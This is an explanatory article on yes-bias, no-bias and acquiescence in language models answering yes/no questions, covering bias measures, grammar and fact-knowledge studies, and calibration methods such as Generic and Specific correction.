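# Yes-bias and acquiescence in language models answering yes/no questions about concepts

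## What a bias toward "yes" is and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It answers a yes/no question by giving every token a probability of coming next. A model has a yes-bias when it answers "yes" more often than "yes" is correct, and a no-bias is the reverse.

A bias toward "yes" matters most where researchers treat a model's answers as facts. A concept question is a yes/no question about whether a text or a thing has a stated property. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses questions about texts, such as "Does the input mention time?" *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2025) uses questions about things. It pairs "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" with the same question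 about a trolley, for which the true answer is "no". Researchers turn such answers into data because "yes" and "no" convert directly into 1 and 0, and anyone can look up what each number stands for. Benara and colleagues, for instance, asked a model a list of questions about each stretch of a spoken story. They used the resulting row of numbers, called a question-answer embedding, to predict brain activity in people who listened to the story.

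### Reading the answer

The simplest method is to take the word the model writes as its answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, told five models to reply with a single word, and 99.4% of the yes/no replies contained only "yes" or "no". Other models comply less often. When Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether one statement about likelihood follows from another, DeepSeek-R1 7B opened with neither word in 61.5% of its replies. A written answer also doesn't show how close the decision was, because a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 may both write "yes".

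Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this. Bhatt and Ivanova add up the probabilities of the tokens that spell "Yes", with and without a space in front, do the same for "No", and record the answer with the larger total. Dividing the "yes" total by the sum of the two totals gives a graded score between 0 and 1, written y below. With written answers, the share of "yes" over many repetitions of the question can be used instead. The drawback of comparing probabilities is that it always gives a "yes" or "no", even when the model would have written something else entirely.

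Researchers who measure yes-bias assume that "yes" affirms what the question states. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, using moral questions in six languages. They had eight models reply in a sentence that began with "yes" or "no", then classified each reply by its opening word and, separately, by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two classifications disagreed on average in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The opening word is therefore a fair record of the answer to a plain question, but not to a negative one.

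### Four reasons for a high yes-rate

The yes-rate is the share of questions that a model answers with "yes". Suppose a model reads 100 news reports and answers "yes" to "Does the text mention time?" for 90 of them. This 90% yes-rate is not enough to show a bias, because at least four things could have produced it.

90 of the reports may in fact mention time. The base rate, the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", would then be 90%, and the model may have made no mistakes.

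Or perhaps only 60 reports give a date or an hour, and the model answers "yes" for another 30 because it also counts words like "former" and "then". This reading of the concept is loose but consistent, since the same model would answer "no" for the same 90 reports if asked whether the text leaves time out altogether. Whether the extra 30 are errors depends on what the researcher meant by "mention".

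A preference for the word "yes" raises the number of "yes" answers to both a question and its reverse. Models can also prefer the word "no". *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "No" when asked whether 1+1 equals 2, because of the form of the answer rather than its meaning.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, whichever word expresses agreement. Like a preference for the word "yes", it produces "yes" to both a question and its reverse, so reversing the question cannot distinguish the two, but changing the answer words can. If the model has to reply "A" for "it does" and "B" for "it does not", a preference for the word "yes" can no longer affect the answer, while a tendency to agree still favours "A". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses neutral labels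 for this purpose and warns against inferring a tendency to agree from a preference for one word.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) described physical situations to models, such as a very dry room, and asked whether using a certain tool would be a wise choice. Most models said "yes" too rarely. The researchers then reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" now favoured the tool. A strict standard for recommending tools should make a model say "yes" less often to the original question and more often to the reversed one, whereas a preference for the word "No" should make it say "yes" less often to both. In four of the 16 models tested this way, the reluctance to recommend the tool came almost entirely from a preference for the word "No". The other twelve were still reluctant after the researchers subtracted that preference.

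### Why accuracy hides the lean

Two rates describe a model's yes/no answers better than accuracy does. The hit rate is the share of "yes" answers among items that have the property, and the false-alarm rate is the share among items that lack it. In the invented example below, two models each judge 100 items, half of which have the property.

| | "Yes" to the 50 items with the property | "Yes" to the 50 items without it | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Bias |
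|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | +0.40 |
| Model B | 25 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | −0.40 |

Both models get 70 items right. Model A says "yes" to nearly all the items that have the property, but also to half of those that don't. Model B says "no" to nearly all the items that lack the property, but also to half of those that have it. Accuracy also depends on the share of items whose correct answer is "yes". *GeoContext* (2026), which covers models that check claims about where a photograph was taken, points out that a model that always says "no" gets every false claim right.

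Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study judgments, splits the two rates into sensitivity and criterion. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains sensitivity as the ability to tell the two kinds of item apart, and the criterion as the tendency to give one answer rather than the other. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the usual formulas are:

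sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and the formulas assume that the evidence has the same spread for both kinds of item. Models A and B both have a sensitivity of 1.28, but A's criterion is −0.64 and B's is +0.64. A negative criterion means a lean toward "yes".

Hasan and colleagues found pairs of models with similar accuracy but opposite biases. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, two sizes of the same model, answered 59.9% and 60.5% of the questions correctly. With valid and invalid inferences weighted equally, the 8B model had a hit rate of about 0.67 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.60, compared with about 0.38 and 0.23 for the 14B model. A correction that helps the 8B model, which leans toward "yes", would therefore harm the 14B model, which leans toward "no".

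A bias toward "yes" cannot explain every failure. It shifts the threshold equally for all texts, so it cannot make the evidence for a property stronger in texts that lack it than in texts that have it. Laubrock observed this reversal when models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Their answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, and removing a bias would not correct that.

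### The two measures

The first measure needs a balanced set, meaning one in which half of the true answers are "yes". Bhatt and Ivanova define it as follows:

bias = (number of "yes" − number of "no") / number of questions

Model A said "yes" 70 times and "no" 30 times, which gives (70 − 30) / 100 = +0.40. A model that always says "yes" scores +1, one that always says "no" scores −1, and one that says each equally often scores 0. The questions must be balanced between true "yes" and "no" answers, because if 80 of 100 true answers were "yes", a model that answered every question correctly would score +0.60.

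On a balanced set with no unclear replies, this formula equals both H + F − 1 and the measure that Hasan and colleagues use, which is accuracy on questions whose true answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose true answer is "no". By that measure, Qwen3 8B has a bias of +0.28 and Qwen3 14B has a bias of −0.39. *RBCorr*, a later paper by Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), reports the distance between the model's mix of answers and an even mix. For yes/no questions, that distance is half the absolute value of the bias above, so it does not show which way a model leans.

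The second measure uses an opposite pair: two questions about the same item, worded so that exactly one of them should be answered "yes". With q for one question and y for the probability of "yes":

bias = y(q) + y(opposite of q) − 1

content = y(q) − y(opposite of q)

Suppose a model reads a short text about a picnic in a park and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for "Does the scene take place outdoors?" and 0.35 for "Does the scene take place indoors?" The bias is 0.95 + 0.35 − 1 = +0.30, and the content is 0.95 − 0.35 = +0.60. The model correctly favours "outdoors", but it also has a bias toward "yes", because the two probabilities should add up to 1 and instead add up to 1.30.

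Since y lies between 0 and 1, the bias and the content both lie between −1 and +1. The bias is +1 when the model is certain of "yes" to both questions, and −1 when it is certain of "no" to both. The content is +1 when the model is certain of "yes" to q and "no" to its opposite, and −1 when it is certain of the reverse. The absolute values of the bias and the content never add up to more than 1, so when the bias is +1, the content is 0 and the answers give no information about the item.

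The formulas follow from a comparison that Huang sets out. Let p₊ = y(q) be the probability that the model endorses "outdoors" when the question names it, and let p₋ = 1 − y(opposite of q) be the probability that it endorses "outdoors" by rejecting "indoors". The bias is p₊ − p₋, and the content is p₊ + p₋ − 1. Huang, Lu and Cai halve the difference, so their bias figures run from −0.5 to +0.5 and must be doubled before they are compared with p₊ − p₋.

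The two measures capture different things. A loose reading of a concept raises the bias on a balanced set because it adds false alarms, but it can leave the bias of an opposite pair at zero because each extra "yes" to one question comes with an extra "no" to the other. A preference for the word "yes" raises both measures, as does a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Opposite pairs can be used without knowing the true answers, but exactly one of the two questions must have "yes" as its true answer. If a story moves from a kitchen to a garden, "yes" is correct for both "indoors" and "outdoors", and the formula would give a model that answers both correctly a bias of +1.

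### Acquiescence in people

Survey researchers studied this problem long before language models existed. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, reviewed decades of evidence and put the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%. Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. These shares are p₊ and p₋ in the formula above, and their difference is a bias of +0.10. Across seven studies, 22% of people agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both. Subtracting the second share from the first is another way to compute the same bias, which gives +0.12 here.

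More recently, political scientists ran six surveys in the United States and China with 53 questions about rumours and political facts, randomly showing each respondent either the original statement or its negation. On all but one question, more people endorsed the claim when that meant agreeing with the statement than when it meant disagreeing with the negation. The gap was sometimes very large. For example, 64% accepted that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016 when they saw the original statement, compared with 22% when they saw its negation. On other questions the two wordings gave nearly the same result. Paying respondents for correct answers did not remove the effect.

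Researchers have since applied the same comparison to models. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) scores 56 language models on psychological questionnaires twice, once from items where agreement indicates a trait and once from items where disagreement does. It attributes the models' apparent consistency to response bias rather than any underlying trait.

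Models may not acquiesce as people do. Krosnick reviews several explanations for acquiescence in people: an agreeable personality, deference to an interviewer of higher status, and the effort saved by not looking for reasons to disagree. None of these obviously applies to a computer program. Bhatt and Ivanova consider another explanation, that people may say "yes" because they hear it more often than "no". If so, a model trained on human language should also lean toward "yes". In Braun's results for English, however, models leaned toward "no" whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement.

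## The same knowledge tested with and without a yes/no question

Researchers can see how the yes/no format affects answers by testing the same knowledge in another format and comparing the results. In studies that did this, the yes/no format led models to lean toward "yes" on grammar and mostly toward "no" on general facts.

### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested three OpenAI models that predate GPT-4: text-davinci-002 (davinci2 below), text-davinci-003 (davinci3 below) and the first ChatGPT. They asked each model "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of 80 sentences. The sentences covered eight points of grammar, such as adverb order, and half of them were grammatical.

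The answers were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of them were "yes". Because the set is balanced, the hit and false-alarm rates follow from each model's accuracy and yes-rate:

| Model | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Bias | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 0.69 | 0.51 | +0.20 | 0.47 |
| davinci3 | 89.1% | 55.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 | +0.78 | 0.64 |
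| ChatGPT | 75.0% | 57.0% | 0.82 | 0.68 | +0.50 | 0.45 |

The models differed much more in their bias than in how well they told the two kinds of sentence apart. Removing the bias would have helped little. By signal detection theory, davinci3 would have been about 63% accurate with a neutral criterion, and the other two about 59%.

The answers were also unstable, with an average of 1.84 of the ten answers to each sentence going against the majority. Keeping only the majority answer for each sentence raised the yes-rate from 74.7% to 85.0%. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for every sentence, 70% of its single answers will be "yes", but over many repetitions the majority answer will be "yes" every time. Taking the majority answer to get a steadier result can therefore increase a bias.

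Eighty native speakers of English judged the same sentences. Each person judged the ten sentences for one point of grammar ten times. People and models did about equally well on the grammatical sentences, but people did far better on the ungrammatical ones. People also became more accurate and more consistent with repetition, while the models as a group did not.

Dentella and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the bias, both of which they called speculation. The models may fall back on "yes" when the answer is unclear, or the bias may come from the training text, in which grammatical English vastly outnumbers ungrammatical English.

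### Comparing matched sentences instead

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tests more than grammar, because a model must also know what "grammatically correct" means. They wrote a second version of each sentence, changing only the feature being tested, and checked whether a model gave the grammatical version the higher probability. A preference for "yes" cannot affect this test, because the model never answers a question.

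The models chose correctly for all or nearly all pairs, except for sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47.1%. The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people had accepted it, with a correlation of 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Among the human participants, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical. Some accepted "themselves" for a single person, as many English speakers do.

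In their last test, Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instruction that people had seen in the original experiment. People had pressed C for "correct" or N for "not correct", while the models had previously replied freely. With the new instruction, the bias toward acceptance disappeared in davinci3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 but remained in davinci2. The two davinci models still performed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants.

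For davinci3, this result separates the lean toward "yes" from the low accuracy. If the lean came from a loose standard of grammar or a tendency to agree, the model should also have favored the letter C. It did not, so the lean probably came from the word "yes" or from the open form of the question. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the new instruction changed the answer words and also spelled out both options, and because a preference for the letter N could have hidden a tendency to agree.

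The original researchers replied in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al*, that people can judge a sentence without seeing a paired sentence, so a model should be able to do so too. If probability reveals grammaticality, they argued, some cut-off should separate the grammatical sentences from the rest. The best cut-off they found had an accuracy of only 0.60 for davinci2 and 0.58 for davinci3, about the same as with the yes/no question. They also criticised the scoring of the C/N test, in which Hu's group had counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as correct.

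Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cut-off should fail even for a model that knows the grammar. In their account, the probability of a sentence s depends on the message m it conveys and on whether the speaker follows the rules (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0):

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

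A rare message can therefore make a grammatical sentence less probable than an ungrammatical one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge" because people seldom write about several moons. The sentences in a matched pair have nearly the same message, so most of the remaining difference in probability comes from grammar. When the researchers pooled English sentences from five collections, a randomly drawn grammatical sentence was more probable than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Within matched pairs, the same two models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time.

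The critics have since compared several ways of spoiling a sentence in eight models (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*). The models gave a "glass of cold laptops" a lower probability than a "glass of water cold", although only the second breaks a rule of grammar. This fits the formula, because cold laptops are an improbable message. But it also shows that a gap in probability can come from meaning as well as grammar, so researchers have to match the meanings before treating the gap as a sign of grammar.

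Other studies examine the numbers a model computes internally while reading a sentence, rather than its answers or probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on these numbers, using ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in standard test collections better than probability did. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) found a similar signal in 25 models, using several collections that included the sentences from this dispute.

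The models therefore hold more information about grammar than their yes/no answers showed. But a classifier has an advantage, because it learns the threshold between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from labelled examples. A model answering a yes/no question has to set that threshold itself, and can set it in a way that favours one answer even when it ranks the sentences correctly by grammaticality.

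### Grammar judgments by newer models

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, the original team (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2025) put the yes/no question to a newer model, ChatGPT-4, using the sentences for four difficult points of grammar. They tested it in September 2023, when the sentences had been public for some months and may have been in its training data. ChatGPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.1% for people. Because it scored above chance on the ungrammatical sentences, the researchers concluded that it lacked the earlier yes-bias. However, it accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences and, as its overall accuracy implies, about 33% of the ungrammatical ones. By the formula for a balanced set, that is still a bias of +0.26, though smaller than before.

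Models also distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well when they give graded ratings. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, a 2025 paper on English and Norwegian, reports that GPT-4 and a large Llama 3 model typically rated grammatical sentences 4 or 5 and ungrammatical ones 1 or 2.

The standard a model applies depends on the instruction. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 120 people and GPT-4o rate a small sample of seven sentences that earlier work had used as tests of grammar. The people's average ratings contradicted the official labels for six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.60 under a neutral instruction, and at 0.89 when it was told to answer as a linguist who studies how people use language. When told to answer as an expert in formal syntax, GPT-4o matched the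 official labels for five of the seven sentences, as did GPT-5.1.

Newer models are still unstable. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test with three runs per model, found that a model's best and worst runs in a language typically differed by 0.22 in accuracy, about twice what chance would produce. Most models scored at or near chance, but the test sentences were chosen because they had tricked a panel of models, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary sentences.

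### Asking for the same facts in two formats

Song, Yu and Yoon made a similar comparison with facts in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, using seven existing collections of questions. Where a collection had open questions, they used GPT-4o to turn each one into two yes/no questions, one based on the correct answer and one on a wrong answer. For example, a question about a film director's home country became "Is the director of film Hotel By The Hour from Austria?" (yes) and the same question about the United States (no). The multiple-choice version put the content into the options, so the model could give the same answer without writing "yes" or "no".

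The researchers also sorted the questions separately for each model, according to what it knew. They either asked an open question or had the model choose between a statement and its opposite. The model could reason first and could answer that it didn't know. They counted a correct answer as knowledge, a wrong answer as a false belief, and an admission of ignorance as missing knowledge. The test sets included questions with positive correct answers and questions with negative ones.

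Their measure starts from Δ, the tendency to answer in the negative. Δ is the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is negative minus the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is positive. It has the opposite sign to the bias defined earlier, so a positive Δ means a lean toward "no". The negative bias score (NBS) compares the two formats:

NBS = 0.5 × (Δ for yes/no − Δ for multiple choice)

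When Llama-3.1-8B lacked the knowledge, its Δ was +0.638 for yes/no questions and −0.154 for multiple choice. The NBS is therefore 0.5 × (0.638 + 0.154), or about +0.40. These are the averages over the seven collections:

| Model | Δ yes/no, fact known | Δ yes/no, false belief | Δ yes/no, knowledge missing | NBS, fact known | NBS, false belief | NBS, knowledge missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
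| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | +0.31 | +0.64 | +0.14 | +0.26 | +0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.34 | +0.56 | +0.83 | +0.11 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.27 | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.21 |

All four models' yes/no answers shifted toward "no" the less they knew. GPT-4o didn't lean either way on facts it knew. Mistral leaned toward "yes" on facts it knew and hardly leaned either way when the knowledge was missing. Size does not explain these differences, since Qwen and Mistral are about the same size and GPT-4o is much larger than either.

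NBS measures only what the yes/no format adds, so a model can be scored as negatively biased even when its yes/no answers lean toward "yes". On PubMedQA, a collection of questions from medical research, GPT-4o leaned toward the positive answer in both formats when it lacked the knowledge, with a Δ of −0.23 for yes/no questions and −0.53 for multiple choice. Because this lean was weaker for yes/no questions, the NBS is +0.15, which counts as a negative bias.

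### Remedies for the lean toward "no"

Song, Yu and Yoon tested several changes to the prompt. For questions where the knowledge was missing, the average NBS of the four models was 0.21 with the plain prompt. Adding a passage with the needed facts lowered it to 0.07.

Letting the model reply "Unanswerable" lowered it further, to 0.04, because "no" answers turned into "Unanswerable" more often than "yes" answers did. But even on facts that Qwen knew, 60% of its correct "no" answers became "Unanswerable", compared with 9% of its correct "yes" answers. A researcher building a table of 1s and 0s would have to decide how to handle the missing entries.

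Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average NBS to 0.28. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the author of a certain novel attended the University of Toronto. When it reasoned first, it identified the author but changed its answer to "no" because it found no widely available information that he had studied there.

The researchers also kept the question and listed "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options, so that the model could answer with a letter. This reduced the lean toward "no" in most cases for every model except Mistral, which suggests that part of the lean comes from writing the word "No". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) links the lean to attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier words when it produces the next one. According to the paper, a model leans toward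 "no" when it gives more weight to the word "No" in its instructions than to "Yes". Attention is probably not the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered this difference in weight but raised the average NBS. Hasan and colleagues expect calibration to remove many leans of this kind.

### Loose standards and missing knowledge

The opposite results for grammar and facts suggest that a loose standard may make a model say "yes" too often, while missing knowledge may make it say "no" too often. The evidence is better for the effect of missing knowledge.

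A loose standard of grammaticality can explain some of the "yes" answers. Many people also accept "Gary still perhaps drives to work", and the experiment with GPT-4o shows that a model's judgments change with the standard it is told to apply. But a loose standard cannot explain the answers of davinci3, which accepted 84% of the ungrammatical sentences, far more than people did, and lost its bias when the answer options were changed to C and N. If the early models said "yes" because they could not tell whether a sentence was grammatical, as Dentella and colleagues suggested, then missing knowledge led them to say "yes", the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

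For facts, the rise in Δ from known to missing knowledge fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the questions a model cannot answer may differ from the rest in other ways. The passages give stronger evidence, because the lean toward "no" shrank when they supplied the missing facts for the same questions. But missing knowledge doesn't always lead to "no". On PubMedQA, Llama, Mistral and GPT-4o leaned toward "yes" on questions they could not answer, and only Qwen leaned toward "no".

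Both results could also arise if a model that doesn't know the answer gives whichever answer is usual for that kind of question. Most sentences in its training text are grammatical, and medical papers on whether a molecule affects survival may often report that it does, so the usual answer to those questions would be "yes". It would be "no" for a specific claim about where an obscure film director was born, which is more likely to be false than true. Neither study tested this explanation. The studies also had no models in common, so differences between models could account for part of the difference in results.

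When a model answers a concept question such as "Does the input mention time?", the text it reads supplies the evidence, much as the added passages did. When the models had those passages and already knew the facts, Δ for yes/no questions was only +0.04 for Llama, +0.19 for Qwen, −0.10 for Mistral and 0.00 for GPT-4o. Missing knowledge should therefore matter less for questions about a text than for questions about little-known things, which the model has to answer from its training alone.

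## Sixteen models asked whether things have properties, and two ways to calibrate them

Bhatt and Ivanova measured the bias of 16 models toward yes or no, both on questions that a model must answer from its training and on questions that come with a sentence of evidence. They then tried to remove the bias by calibration, which means measuring a model's preference for one answer and subtracting it from the scores before choosing an answer.

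### Turning sentence pairs into questions

Both sets of questions came from existing collections of minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that differ in one word or phrase. The first collection, COMPS, pairs a true sentence such as "An iguana basks in the sun" with a false one such as "A trolley basks in the sun". Bhatt and Ivanova turned each sentence into a question ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?"), so every pair gives one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no". They used the version of COMPS in which the false sentence names a randomly chosen thing, because earlier work had found that models tell true sentences from false ones best in this version. They drew a balanced sample of 2,100 questions from the 7,184 in this version.

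The other collection, EWoK, puts a sentence of context before each question: "Chao is making Yan's job easier. Is Chao helping Yan?" Replacing "easier" with "harder" reverses the answer, and so does replacing "helping" with "hindering", so the answer is "yes" for two of the four combinations and "no" for the other two. The 2,056 questions cover 11 subjects, including social interactions and physical relations. Answering them requires both the context and knowledge of the concepts, such as that making someone's job easier is a way of helping.

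The 16 models come from the Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo families. All are open-weight, so anyone can download them and read the probabilities they compute. Bhatt and Ivanova used two sizes from each family, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They tested every model with the question alone, and again with a one-line instruction and two worked examples, one answered "yes" and the other "no".

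They compared the total probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as logarithms, which turn the division of probabilities into subtraction. With these logarithms as the "yes" score and the "no" score, the model's answer is "yes" when the gap between them is positive:

gap = "yes" score − "no" score

A conference poster by Bhatt and Ivanova includes the question "Sally pays salary to Harry. Is Sally Harry's boss?" The "yes" score is −4.675 and the "no" score is −5.179, so the answer counts as "yes" by a margin of 0.504. These scores are log probabilities, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.9% and 0.6%, so the model would almost certainly have written something other than "yes" or "no".

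### How the lean changed with the questions

When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the property questions. On the context questions, Falcon still leaned toward "yes", but MPT, Qwen and OLMo leaned toward "no". Models in the same family always leaned the same way on the same set of questions with the same prompt.

The prompt also affected the answers. With the instruction and the two examples, MPT switched to "no" on the property questions and Falcon switched to "no" on the context questions. The examples reduced the lean in every family except MPT. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest that MPT was too weak to benefit from a longer prompt, since its smaller version was trained on 1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.5 to 4 trillion for similar models in the other families. The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from only one family.

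A fixed preference for the word "yes" cannot produce these reversals. They also don't fit the idea that models lean toward "no" when they lack knowledge, because the models leaned toward "yes" on the questions they had to answer from memory. This second point is not decisive, because the property questions were easy and the models may have known most of the answers.

Because the models showed biases toward both "yes" and "no", Bhatt and Ivanova doubt that people say "yes" too often merely because they hear it more often than "no". They attribute the human bias mainly to social pressure. Their results count against the simplest version of the language explanation, in which the more common answer is always favored. But a model could also learn from its training text which answer is usual for each kind of question, and the study does not rule that out.

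Instruction tuning reduced the bias. Each row below compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Cohen's d, the effect size, is the difference divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

| Questions | Prompt | Average change in bias | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Question alone | −0.156 | 1.306 |
| Property | Two examples | −0.146 | 0.837 |
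| Context | Question alone | −0.040 | 0.291 |
| Context | Two examples | −0.166 | 0.736 |

These figures show a reduction only if they measure change in the size of the bias, regardless of its direction, as Bhatt and Ivanova's reading implies. For a model that leans toward "no", a negative change in the signed bias would mean a stronger lean.

### Calibrating with an empty question

The idea of subtracting a model's preference is older than this study. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label the next one "Positive" or "Negative". GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. Reordering the same four examples could move the accuracy of a small version of the model from 54.3% to 93.4%.

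Often only the classification threshold was wrong. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for many negative reviews, but an even higher one for positive reviews. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.68 increased accuracy to 94%.

Finding that threshold normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimated it without any by keeping the instructions and examples and replacing the review with "N/A". Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, an unbiased model should give each label a probability of 0.5. In one example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each probability for a real review by the probability for the empty one, and chooses the label with the larger result. It therefore chooses "Positive" when

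p(Positive) / 0.618 > p(Negative) / 0.382

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, this means p(Positive) must be above 0.618. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs, since no single one is perfectly neutral.

The gains were sometimes large. With eight examples, the small version's accuracy on film reviews rose from 54.0% to 82.0%. But when the largest version judged whether one statement follows from another, a task with two possible answers, its accuracy rose or fell by less than two points.

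### Generic: subtracting the preference without a question

Bhatt and Ivanova's first correction, which they call Generic, removes the instruction and examples along with the question. The model reads only the marker that begins every text, and the researchers record how probable "Yes" and "No" are as the first word. They then subtract each of these scores from the matching score for a real question:

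corrected "yes" score = "yes" score − "yes" score after the start marker

corrected "no" score = "no" score − "no" score after the start marker

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

corrected gap = gap − gap after the start marker

The correction moves the threshold for "yes" from zero to the model's gap between "yes" and "no" with no input. This would work if the bias came from how common the two words are in general. But a text may begin with "No" for reasons unrelated to answering a question, as in "No one knows", so the model's preference at the start of a text may not match its preference after a question.

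### Specific: subtracting the average gap

The second correction, Specific, estimates the preference from the questions themselves. If half of the true answers are "yes", an unbiased model's "yes" and "no" scores should be about equal on average, so any difference between the averages measures the preference.

Bhatt and Ivanova divided each set of questions into five parts. To correct the answers in one part, they computed half the average gap over the other four:

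c = ½ × (average "yes" score − average "no" score)

They repeated this until they had corrected all five parts, so no question contributed to its own correction. A model that leans toward "yes" has a positive c, and removing the lean means lowering its "yes" scores and raising its "no" scores:

corrected "yes" score = "yes" score − c

corrected "no" score = "no" score + c

corrected gap = gap − 2c = gap − average gap

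The halving in c allows for its being used twice, once on each score.

The paper's text gives the opposite sign, with c "added to YES questions and subtracted from NO questions". If this means the "yes" and "no" scores, the correction would double the average gap between them instead of removing it. If it means questions whose true answer is "yes" or "no", the method would need the answers in advance. The poster describes subtracting the average "yes" score from each "yes" score and the average "no" score from each "no" score, which gives the formula above. The published results also fit subtraction, because the bias fell to nearly zero.

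To illustrate the difference with an invented example, suppose a model's average scores on the held-out questions are −1.2 for "yes" and −2.0 for "no". The average gap is +0.8, so c is 0.4. After the start marker alone, the scores are −9.0 for "yes" and −11.0 for "no", a gap of +2.0.

| Question | "Yes" score | "No" score | Gap | Gap after Generic | Gap after Specific | Gap with the printed sign |
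|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an iguana bask in the sun? | −0.5 | −1.9 | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Does a trolley bask in the sun? | −1.3 | −1.6 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −0.5 | +1.1 |

Without correction, the model answers "yes" to both questions. Generic calibration subtracts too much and turns both answers into "no". Specific calibration gets both right. Using the sign as printed makes the wrong "yes" about the trolley more certain.

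Specific closely resembles *Batch Calibration* (2023), which subtracts each answer's average log-probability over a batch of unlabelled questions. Neither method uses the true answers, and both correct the model properly only if the questions are balanced.

### How well the corrections worked

The table gives the change relative to the uncorrected answers, averaged over the 16 models. A −100% change in bias means the average bias fell to zero, and a change below −100% means it reversed.

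| Questions and prompt | Bias, Generic | Accuracy, Generic | Bias, Specific | Accuracy, Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, question alone | −151% | −13.1% | −102% | +1.4% |
| Context, question alone | −136% | −6.1% | −91% | +2.1% |
| Property, two examples | −56% | +2.1% | −93% | +7.2% |
| Context, two examples | −208% | −0.9% | −106% | +5.3% |

Generic overcorrected in three of the four cases. A change of −151% means the average bias reversed and shrank to about half its original size. A change of −208% means it reversed and grew by 8%. Bhatt and Ivanova describe this last result as a flip and a doubling, but a bias that reversed and doubled would show a change of −300%.

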